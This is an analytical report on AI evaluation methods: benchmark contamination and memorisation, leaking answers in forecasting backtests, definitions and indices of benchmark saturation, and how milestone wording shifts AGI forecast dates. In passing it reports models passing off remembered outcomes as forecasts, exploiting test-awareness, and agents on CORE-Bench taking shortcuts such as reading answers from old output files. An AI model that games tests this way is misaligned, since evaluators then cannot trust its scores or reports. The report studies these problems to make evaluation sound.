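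Several tests on software projects also found little or no drop. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) tested 13 model configurations on bugs from January 2025 and on bugs from March and April. Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later bugs, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. The benchmark has 294 tasks, so the standard error on that difference would be four or five points even if the tasks were split equally between the two periods. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate stayed roughly steady across bugs reported between early 2024 and early 2025.

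Gaps between benchmarks are larger but harder to interpret. A March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 fixed 39.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% of the newer ones collected by Badertdinov and colleagues. Memorization may explain some of that gap, but people had checked the older tasks by hand, while the newer ones were collected automatically and may include some that nobody could solve from the description. The choice of benchmark also affects the comparison with DeepSeek's previous version, which was 4.5 points behind on the older bugs and level on the newer ones.

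Faulty tasks are common even in well-known benchmarks. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because it seemed less contaminated. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A correct fix can fail a faulty test, so switching to newer but less carefully checked tasks can lower scores without any change in what models remember.

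A test can be contaminated by training data even if scores don't fall after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But when the team asked three models to fill in words blanked out of abstracts from the same collection of papers, the models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the later papers.

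The wording of the question therefore matters. A model may remember an abstract well enough to fill in a missing word but get no help from that memory on a multi-step problem based on the paper's theorem. Zhang and colleagues also had a model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop in performance after the cutoff. They warn that such drops are a fragile sign of contamination. The result also supports memory as the explanation for the original drop, since newer problems that were simply harder should have stayed harder unless the rewriting changed their difficulty.

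### Telling memory from difficulty

Newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen a benchmark, which makes it hard to measure the effect of exposure by comparing models that have seen the benchmark with models that haven't. Xiao and Cheng tried this comparison with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but for nine of the benchmarks there was no unexposed model.

A better design changes the familiar wording or names in both old and new tasks while keeping the tasks themselves the same. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) renamed files and functions, reordered code and reworded bug reports without changing what the programs did. They tested GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-bench Verified and on 110 tasks created after the model's release.

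| Tasks | Original form | Rewritten form |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The effect of familiarity is the difference between the two drops:

(old original − old rewritten) − (new original − new rewritten)

Here it is 11.2 points. The new tasks are clearly harder, but this doesn't bias the result as it would a simple before-and-after comparison, because each set is compared with its own rewritten version. If rewriting made every task harder, scores on the new tasks should have dropped too. This check is weaker than it looks, though, because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the new tasks, and a proportional drop would have been just four or five tasks.

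On the old tasks, most of the drop in performance came from changing names. This suggests that the model was familiar with these projects, which is different from remembering the fixes. Programmers also work faster in code they know, so this familiarity helps people who use the model on those projects, but it doesn't carry over to a company's private code.

Developers who control the training can test the effect of leaked questions more directly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, compares two matched runs of a late training stage, one with leaked benchmark questions and one without. Some scores were substantially higher with the leak, while others barely changed. On a set of LeetCode problems, the model scored close to zero either way. The experiment is imperfect because removing the leaked questions also removed useful practice on similar ones.

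Researchers can also check whether a model's answer looks memorized. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 534 Linux crashes, where many different changes can stop the same crash. The agents' first attempts stopped 74% of the crashes, but only about 20% of their fixes matched the developers' own in structure and logic. The match rate was up to 25% higher for bugs that developers had fixed before the model's cutoff.

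Wu and colleagues removed from SWE-bench Verified the tasks whose fixes were probably in the training data. The best system's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, which turns a pass into a fail if the pass mark is 75%. Across models, the relative drop shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025, which the team reads as a sign that newer models depend less on memory. That is plausible, but the remaining tasks may also be slightly harder, which would lower weak models' scores by a larger proportion than strong models' scores.

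Contamination matters less for rankings if it affects all models similarly. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 older public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. For those models, contamination was much more likely to undermine a claim that a model had passed 80% than a claim that it had outscored another model.

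### Forecasting events that have already happened

Tests of AI forecasting are especially easy for training data to distort, because a single remembered fact can settle a question. Waiting for real outcomes takes months, so researchers often use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if it didn't know the results. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes how models recall outcomes from training and present them as predictions. Its method splits a model's reasoning into claims, dates each one and estimates how much the forecast depended on information from after the forecast date.

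Using only events after the cutoff solves the memory problem, but a model that can search the web may still find the answer. Most backtests limit searches to pages dated before the question. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions each and found that later information often got through and substantially inflated forecasting scores. A page can keep its old date after someone updates it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) therefore adds three defences to the date filter: a model that screens results for leaks, date limits on other data tools, and a block on the websites used to settle the questions.

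*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a backtest in 2026 asks whether two countries will sign a treaty by 2030. If the organisers can already score the question, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2030. A model that knows it is in a backtest can work this out without knowing anything about the countries. The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could already be confirmed.

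Leakage may change rankings much more in forecasting than in the benchmarks that Xiao and Cheng studied. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared model rankings on 208 forecasting questions with rankings on 94 that resolved after the models' cutoffs. The correlation was only 0.53, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. Leakage doesn't explain all of the difference, since 46 of the 94 questions were new additions and rankings based on so few questions are noisy.

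Live tests avoid these problems by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025, gathered background research in late October and resolved the questions in January 2026. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. About 29% of the questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who always answered 29% would score about 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134.

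Gemini 3 Pro came out after the research stage, so Bosse and colleagues gave it GPT-5's saved notes and told it that the date was still October. This kept later web pages out, but the result still depends on the model's training data having ended before the events. A test avoids relying on a stated cutoff only if the model makes its forecasts before the outcomes are known, and the model's maker may have replaced it by the time those forecasts can be scored.

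## When a benchmark counts as saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so its scores no longer distinguish between them. This can happen even if no model has memorised the test. METR's time horizon measurements reached a similar limit at 16 hours. A saturated safety test can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Evaluators usually retire saturated benchmarks, but retiring one too early discards a working measure, and waiting too long leads people to mistake noise for progress.

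At least four definitions of saturation are in use. A benchmark may count as saturated when the best score passes a fixed value such as 90%, when models match human experts, when models reach the highest score that the benchmark's faulty questions allow, or when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically.

### One test, many dates

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts answered correctly but most skilled non-experts got wrong, even with web access. The table applies several thresholds to the scores of 138 models in *GPQA Diamond* (2026) by Vals AI, an independent testing company. The human scores come from *GPQA* (2023), the paper by Rein, Hou and colleagues that introduced the test, and the estimate of faulty questions comes from the reference site LabIndex. The last row uses an index explained below.

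| Definition | Threshold | First reached by | Model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, wider GPQA set | 65% | o1 | December 2024 |
| Experts, without clear mistakes | 74% | o3-mini | January 2025 |
| Experts, Diamond questions | 81.3% | o3 | April 2025 |
| Fixed score | 90% | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 |
| Ceiling left by faulty questions | about 95% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 |
| Top five models bunched together | index of 0.9 | five models together | between May and September 2026 |

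The dates span at least 17 months, and three of them are for "human level" alone. The often-quoted 65% comes from a larger set of GPQA questions. The 81.3% is for the correct set, but those questions were chosen partly because experts had answered them correctly, so new experts would probably score lower. Small margins also matter, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, missed 81.3% by one question.

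GPQA Diamond could still measure progress after models matched experts. The best score rose another 11 points in the ten months after o3 passed the experts. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called the benchmark "clearly saturated" only in May 2026. The same article argues that a benchmark made of optimisation problems needn't count as saturated when models reach the human baseline, because they can keep improving on it.

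Whether a model reaches a 95% threshold can depend on who runs the test. Vals AI gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 95.45%. *GPQA Diamond*, from There's AI For That, lists the developer's own figure of 94.3% and shows no model at 95% or above. The two Gemini scores differ by about two questions.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines lost separation differently, counting a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the best model and the median one is less than 5% of the possible score range. On Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list, that gap is 15 points, so the benchmark isn't saturated by this rule, even though Vals AI has archived it as saturated. The list includes many old and small models, and removing the weakest 90 would bring the gap just under five points, reversing the verdict without changing any score.

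### Faulty questions as a ceiling

A model that knows the subject will lose a point on any question whose answer in the official key is wrong. The ceiling of about 95% comes from an Epoch AI estimate, relayed by LabIndex, that 5–10% of GPQA questions are invalid.

This ceiling is approximate. A model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed among four options on the rest would average 96.25% if 5% of the questions were invalid, and 92.5% if 10% were. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Models may also do better than guessing on invalid questions, in some cases because they have memorised the answer key. Mistakes in a test can also be predictable, as a post by an NYU research group notes. For example, the writer may have relied on a common misconception, so a test taker can often give the "right" answer to a bad question.

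The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified seemed to hit such a ceiling in early 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly tests that reject correct fixes. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so if no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the best model's score.

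Then in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, above the ceiling implied by the count of faulty tasks. It must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. Memorisation may explain some of this, since OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 solve 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. But when Anthropic left out the tasks that looked memorised, Mythos lost at most 3.5 points of its 13-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6. The site LM Market Cap lists a top score of 95% and a gap of 7.4 points between the first and fifth models, which is more than the best score had gained in the six months before the audit, when scores had plateaued.

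Faults can also raise scores. Frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months, even though about 30% of its tasks are broken. OpenAI found that some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100%, which gives about 70% here, therefore gives the ceiling only if every broken task is unsolvable.

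A benchmark's average error rate can also hide much higher rates in some subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed from MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects. A plateau in virology scores would be very weak evidence about what models know of viruses.

Repairing the questions can restore some of a benchmark's range. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in the main tiers of its mathematics test, and scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But when the top models make few real mistakes, bad questions can decide their order. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before revision and second from the top afterwards.

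### The gap between first and fifth

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the loss of separation between top models. It calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observable level. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might still outperform the others.

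Their index needs the number of questions *n*, the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅, with scores written as fractions. The first step is to estimate the standard error of the difference between the two scores:

SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^α)

The usual formula would divide by *n*, which means setting α to 1. Akhtar and colleagues set it to 0.5, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest ones would otherwise have tiny standard errors and hardly ever count as saturated. The next steps compare the gap with the noise and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1:

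*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Saturation is "very low" below 0.01, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, "moderate" up to 0.7, "high" up to 0.9 and "very high" from 0.9 up.

For GPQA Diamond, the study lists Grok 4 in first place with 87.7% and GLM 4.6 in fifth with 82.9%. The square root of 198 is about 14.1, so

SE = √((0.877 × 0.123 + 0.829 × 0.171) / 14.1) ≈ 0.133

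*R* = 0.048 / 0.133 ≈ 0.36

*S* = exp(−0.36²) ≈ 0.88

That makes saturation "high". The study's data list 564 questions for GPQA Diamond instead of 198, but this error would only lower the index to 0.80, which is still "high".

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from AI developers' own reports. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. The share with high or very high saturation rose from 43% among benchmarks less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old. That trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the team analysed all the properties together. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with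 open-ended answers.

The result for test size is partly built into the formula. If the same five GPQA scores came from 100 times as many questions, the index would drop from 0.88 to 0.27. Large tests do separate models better, but the study would have found some association even if test size had no effect on the scores.

Keeping the questions private didn't seem to help either, which is surprising given how much exposure can inflate scores. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. The result is still a reason not to rely on secrecy alone, since developers can learn what kind of questions a test asks without seeing them.

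### Stable order, unstable labels

Akhtar and colleagues also recalculated the index with other settings. They compared the orderings of the 60 benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, and counted how many benchmarks stayed in the same category.

| Change from the default | Rank correlation | Same category |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
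| α = 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

With α set to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep their category, although the order of the 60 hardly changes. The team emphasises the stable order and notes that most benchmarks move only to a neighbouring category. But the claim that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" depends on the categories, so a stable order is not enough to support it.

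The arithmetic explains how both can be true. Changing α raises each index to a power:

*S*(α) = *S*(0)^(*n*^α)

The order of the benchmarks changes only because they have different numbers of questions. If they all had the same number, they would all get the same power and their order couldn't change, but their values would still move up or down across the fixed boundaries between categories. The table applies the formula to GPQA Diamond and three other benchmarks from the study.

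| Benchmark | Questions | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.996, very high | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.99, very high | 0.88, high | 0.16, low |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.98, very high | 0.55, moderate | under 0.01, very low |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.97, very high | 0.22, low | under 0.01, very low |

Only the top two benchmarks ever swap places, but every benchmark changes category when α goes from 0.5 to 1. Lowering α always raises the index, so the count of 29 saturated benchmarks could not fall at α = 0 or rise at α = 1. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks need replacing first, but a poor way to count how many need replacing. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) already applies the categories, with the same default settings, to seven writing benchmarks.

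The labels are still unreliable at α = 1, the usual statistical choice. Suppose five models are equally good and their errors are independent. Luck alone would put the best about 2.3 standard errors of a single score above the fifth, which makes *R* about 1.6 and the index about 0.07. The test would be labeled "low saturation" even though it can't separate the models at all. So GPQA Diamond's 0.16 in the last column is no evidence that its top five models differed in ability.

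The default errs in the other direction for large tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points. That gap is nearly nine standard errors at the test's real size, far too large to be luck, but only 1.2 with the default. The study's own yes-or-no test of whether two scores differ requires 1.96, so even these models would count as indistinguishable with the default settings. The formula also treats the scores as independent, although all models answer the same questions. If they tend to miss the same ones, the gap's true standard error is even smaller.

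Another weakness is that Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as an estimate of the highest possible one. The best model is therefore always at the ceiling, and the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its top scores are around 79%. The team describes it as stagnated, but bases that judgement on the scores rather than the index. In slides presenting the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough.

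The index also depends on which models are listed when it is calculated. For the five best models that Vals AI lists on GPQA Diamond, it was 0.83 (high saturation) at the end of 2025. It fell to about 0.6 (moderate) in February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro pulled ahead of the others, and rose to 0.97 (very high) by September. The best score also reached the supposed ceiling of 95% in February, so the test became saturated by that definition in the same month that the index fell.

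### What CORE-Bench could still measure

A benchmark that no longer separates models by accuracy may separate them in other ways. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied this with CORE-Bench Hard. Each of its 45 tasks gives an agent the code and data from a research paper, and the agent must get the code running and report a particular result.

High-scoring agents exposed faults in the test that weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal. The team read records of what the high-scoring agents did and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In one task, for example, an agent could read the answer from an old output file without running anything. The team fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, so the test then had 39 tasks.

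Accuracy stayed saturated on the corrected version. One agent solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 38. With so few tasks, a score of 38 has a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99.5%. Top agents did about as well on 19 tasks drawn mostly from other fields, including physics and engineering, which suggests they hadn't merely adapted to the original subjects.

Yet agents with equal accuracy differed in other respects. GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4 at high effort for the same score of 97.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so a user could gain a lot by choosing the right harness for each task. When the team ran five agents repeatedly and asked how confident they were, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at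 telling successes from failures, so it would not help a user decide which results to check.

The benchmark is saturated only for some pairings of model and harness. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex software and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source alternative. GPT-5.4 therefore still has plenty of room to improve in CORE-Agent, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small experiment on whether agents help people reproduce published results. Five of the researchers each made ten attempts, five alone and five with GPT-5.4, drawing on 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Papers were assigned randomly, and each attempt had a three-hour limit. Attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long as those with it, a statistically significant difference. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 attempts without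 AI hit the time limit and none of those with AI did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the person started the agent and it did the whole job.

The participants knew which condition they were in and had a stake in the study, and five people with similar training can't represent researchers in general. The team also had no independently verified results to check the reproductions against, so the experiment measured speed rather than correctness. The experiment didn't use CORE-Bench tasks or compare agents with each other, so it supports a narrower point than the rest of the study. Evaluators can still learn something after a benchmark's accuracy scores have stopped changing by timing people who use the same agents.

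## How the definition of a milestone moves its forecast date

A forecast of "human-level AI" also has a threshold, but it is written in words. Two people who expect the same progress can give dates decades apart if they mean different milestones. Even people who use the same definition can reach opposite verdicts. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra, editor of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed there and called for clearer milestones.

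### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about two milestones, and they reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it.

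| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. The occupation milestone should therefore come no later than the task milestone, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a gap in the first survey of the series too, with an even chance of full automation 122 years away, far later than machine intelligence.

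Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Because the two questions differed in all these ways, we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

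The gap is only ten years at the 10% level, so the two definitions give similar estimates of how soon human-level AI could plausibly arrive. Their even-odds dates are further apart.

The response format also affected the forecast date. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and, for machine intelligence, 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance of machine intelligence in 2040 with the first format and in 2057 with the second, a difference of 17 years. They gave the two formats equal weight to get the published date of 2047, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

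The same researchers thought AI would need 27 years, until 2050, to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AGI Society notes that OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. OpenAI says that an unreleased model produced the proposed proof and that the company then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. The 2050 date is also hard to reconcile with the survey's 2047 forecast for every task, which presumably includes mathematical research.

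The word "every" in both these definitions makes the date depend on the last and hardest item. A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a milder standard, in which machines collectively outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. If machines passed that threshold in 2030 but didn't master the last task until 2060, the two standards would give dates 30 years apart.

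### Predicting what a panel will say

A newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute avoids a single definition. It describes slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030 and asks respondents what share of the panel will later pick each scenario as the best match. The organisers can then settle the question just by counting votes, without an official definition of AGI.

A critic on a discussion forum objected that the answers confuse how likely a scenario is with how clearly it will match what happens. Suppose someone sees a 51% chance of an AI breakthrough so dramatic that everyone would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of almost no progress. Should this person answer 51%, or 100% because everyone would choose "rapid" if the more likely outcome happened?

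Either answer can be right, depending on whether the organisers want the average share over the two possible outcomes, which is 51%, or the median share, which is 100%. The instructions therefore have to specify which one respondents should give. Even then, the objection stands, because people who expect very different futures can give the same answer. One person may answer 30% because they see a 30% chance that everyone will choose "rapid". Another may be sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid". Also asking for the probability that a majority will choose "rapid" would separate them, since the first person would say 30% and the second 0%.

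The critic cited the gap between tasks and occupations as a warning about wording. One of the survey's co-authors agreed that framing matters in general, but replied that people can reasonably take "tasks" and "occupations" to mean different things. That is a fair defence of the respondents, but it doesn't show that the three-scenario question is free of framing effects. As the critic pointed out, nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording from answers to only one version. The scenarios are also open to interpretation, because people disagree about how far even "slow progress" goes beyond existing AI.

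### Four conditions at once

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has two well-known questions with more concrete definitions. The first is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The second, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets a higher standard. The table uses the wording of the first question and takes the conditions of the second from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and the blog Forecasting AI Futures. For each question, a single unified system must meet all four conditions.

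| Type of condition | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test worthy of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to expose the machine |
| Understanding and knowledge | 90% on Winograd questions, which test what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 90% on average across the subjects of the MMLU exam |
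| Technical skill | Match the top quarter of students on the SAT's mathematics section | Do well on the APPS programming test |
| Learning or acting | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Direct a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari |

A milestone with several conditions is reached only when the last one is met. If each of four conditions has an even chance of being met by some deadline, the chance that all four are met is 50% if they always arrive together, but only 6% if they are independent. If the uncertainty about each date follows the same bell curve, the median date for the whole milestone is one standard deviation later when the conditions are independent than when they arrive together. If the standard deviation is two years, the median is two years later.

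People disagree about which condition is delaying the weaker milestone. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the Turing test, the only condition with an opponent trying to make the system fail. In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick said that only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd condition, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test.

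Those are three different models, and the question requires a single system, though a newer model could presumably do all three. The Turing test is a bigger problem. GPT-4.5's conversations lasted only five minutes, and it needed a scripted persona to beat 50%. A Loebner judge might have been much harder to fool, but the contest no longer runs, so nobody can enter a model to find out. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, resolved as "Ambiguous".

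The Atari condition has a different problem. In 2020, learning this game quickly was a natural test of general ability, but AI companies now have little commercial reason to work on it. The milestone could therefore go unmet for years because nobody tries, or a hobbyist could meet it next week. A language model may also have read guides to the game, so it is unclear how much of its play would count as learning.

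The SAT condition shows how an edit can change the verdict. The original text, reprinted in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than that, so it could answer every question correctly and still fail the condition. Later wording drops the limit. Under the original text, disputes over whether a system qualifies go to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. The date could depend on one person's vote if a system is borderline.

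In early 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI on Metaculus was 11 December 2026. By late October it was 17 October 2027. The milestone was about two years away both times, although AI had improved a lot in between. The median stays the same distance away when forecasters think a milestone is equally likely to arrive in any given month, because each month without an announcement moves it back by a month. The later date may reflect the wait for the remaining conditions to be met more than expectations of AI progress.

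The median forecast for general AI has moved more. On Metaculus it was April 2030 in early 2025, moved to June 2033 by late October, and was September 2032 in March 2026. By late 2026 it was back at 15 April 2030. Hundreds of people joined the question over this period, so a change in who was forecasting may explain some of the movement.

The date also depends on how forecasts are summarized. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market with the same criteria, showed an expected date of 2036 in spring 2026, four years later than Metaculus's 2032. Part of that gap may come from comparing Manifold's average with Metaculus's median, since a few forecasts of 2060 or 2090 make an average later but hardly affect a median.

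Allowing some failures can make a definition less dependent on one awkward condition. AGI Society describes a test by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage in which success on at least eight of ten tasks counts as strong evidence of generality. If AI has an independent 90% chance of managing each task by some date, it has a 35% chance of managing all ten and a 93% chance of managing at least eight.

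### When a company would rather lose its engineers

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. This definition is closer to what matters than an old video game, but no company is likely to run the experiment, so forecasters need a measurable substitute.

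The project's model first used METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge two "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the horizon's growth will speed up. A researcher who helped develop the measure also points out on METR's website that a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project either with normal feedback from a manager or with none. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human, so results on them can't show which meaning is correct.

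The same researcher warns that a single parameter of the model can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. This parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", determines whether each doubling of the horizon is harder or easier than the last. A simplified version shows why it matters so much. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

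months = *T* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

or simply *T* × *n* if *r* is 1. Suppose the horizon is six hours at the start of 2026 and the first doubling takes six months. Three working years, or about 6,100 hours, are then ten doublings away, and one working year is about 8.4.

| Each doubling takes | Months to three working years | Months to one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 27 | 25 |
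| 10% less | 39 | 35 |
| The same time | 60 | 50 |
| 10% more | 96 | 74 |
| 20% more | 156 | 109 |

Down the first column, the date moves from 2028 to the end of 2038. The real model applies the factor to effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in software, so its dates differ from these. In the table, lowering the required horizon from three years to one brings the date forward by less than two months if each doubling is 20% quicker than the last, and by almost four years if each is 20% slower. People who disagree about the growth factor will therefore disagree about how much the definition matters.

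In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift because they are less unsure what value an automated coder would need. In a simple version of this method, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every *T* months, so the time until an automated coder is

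months = *T* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

where *u* is the present uplift and *A* the uplift needed. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 21 months, or May 2028.

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, delays the date by only about four months. The estimate of present uplift matters much more, and people disagree about how useful AI coding tools already are. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would push it back to the spring of 2030.

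All three methods gave similar dates, though the three authors' overall forecasts still differed widely:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A common definition removes only some of the disagreement between forecasters, but it makes the rest easier to see. These three share a definition, a model and most of their evidence. They nearly agree on how soon an automated coder could arrive, but differ by 40 years on how late it might arrive.

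### The November forecasts

Three months later the group moved its dates forward and changed its main milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on a "superhuman AI researcher". A company with one would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They all now expect one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

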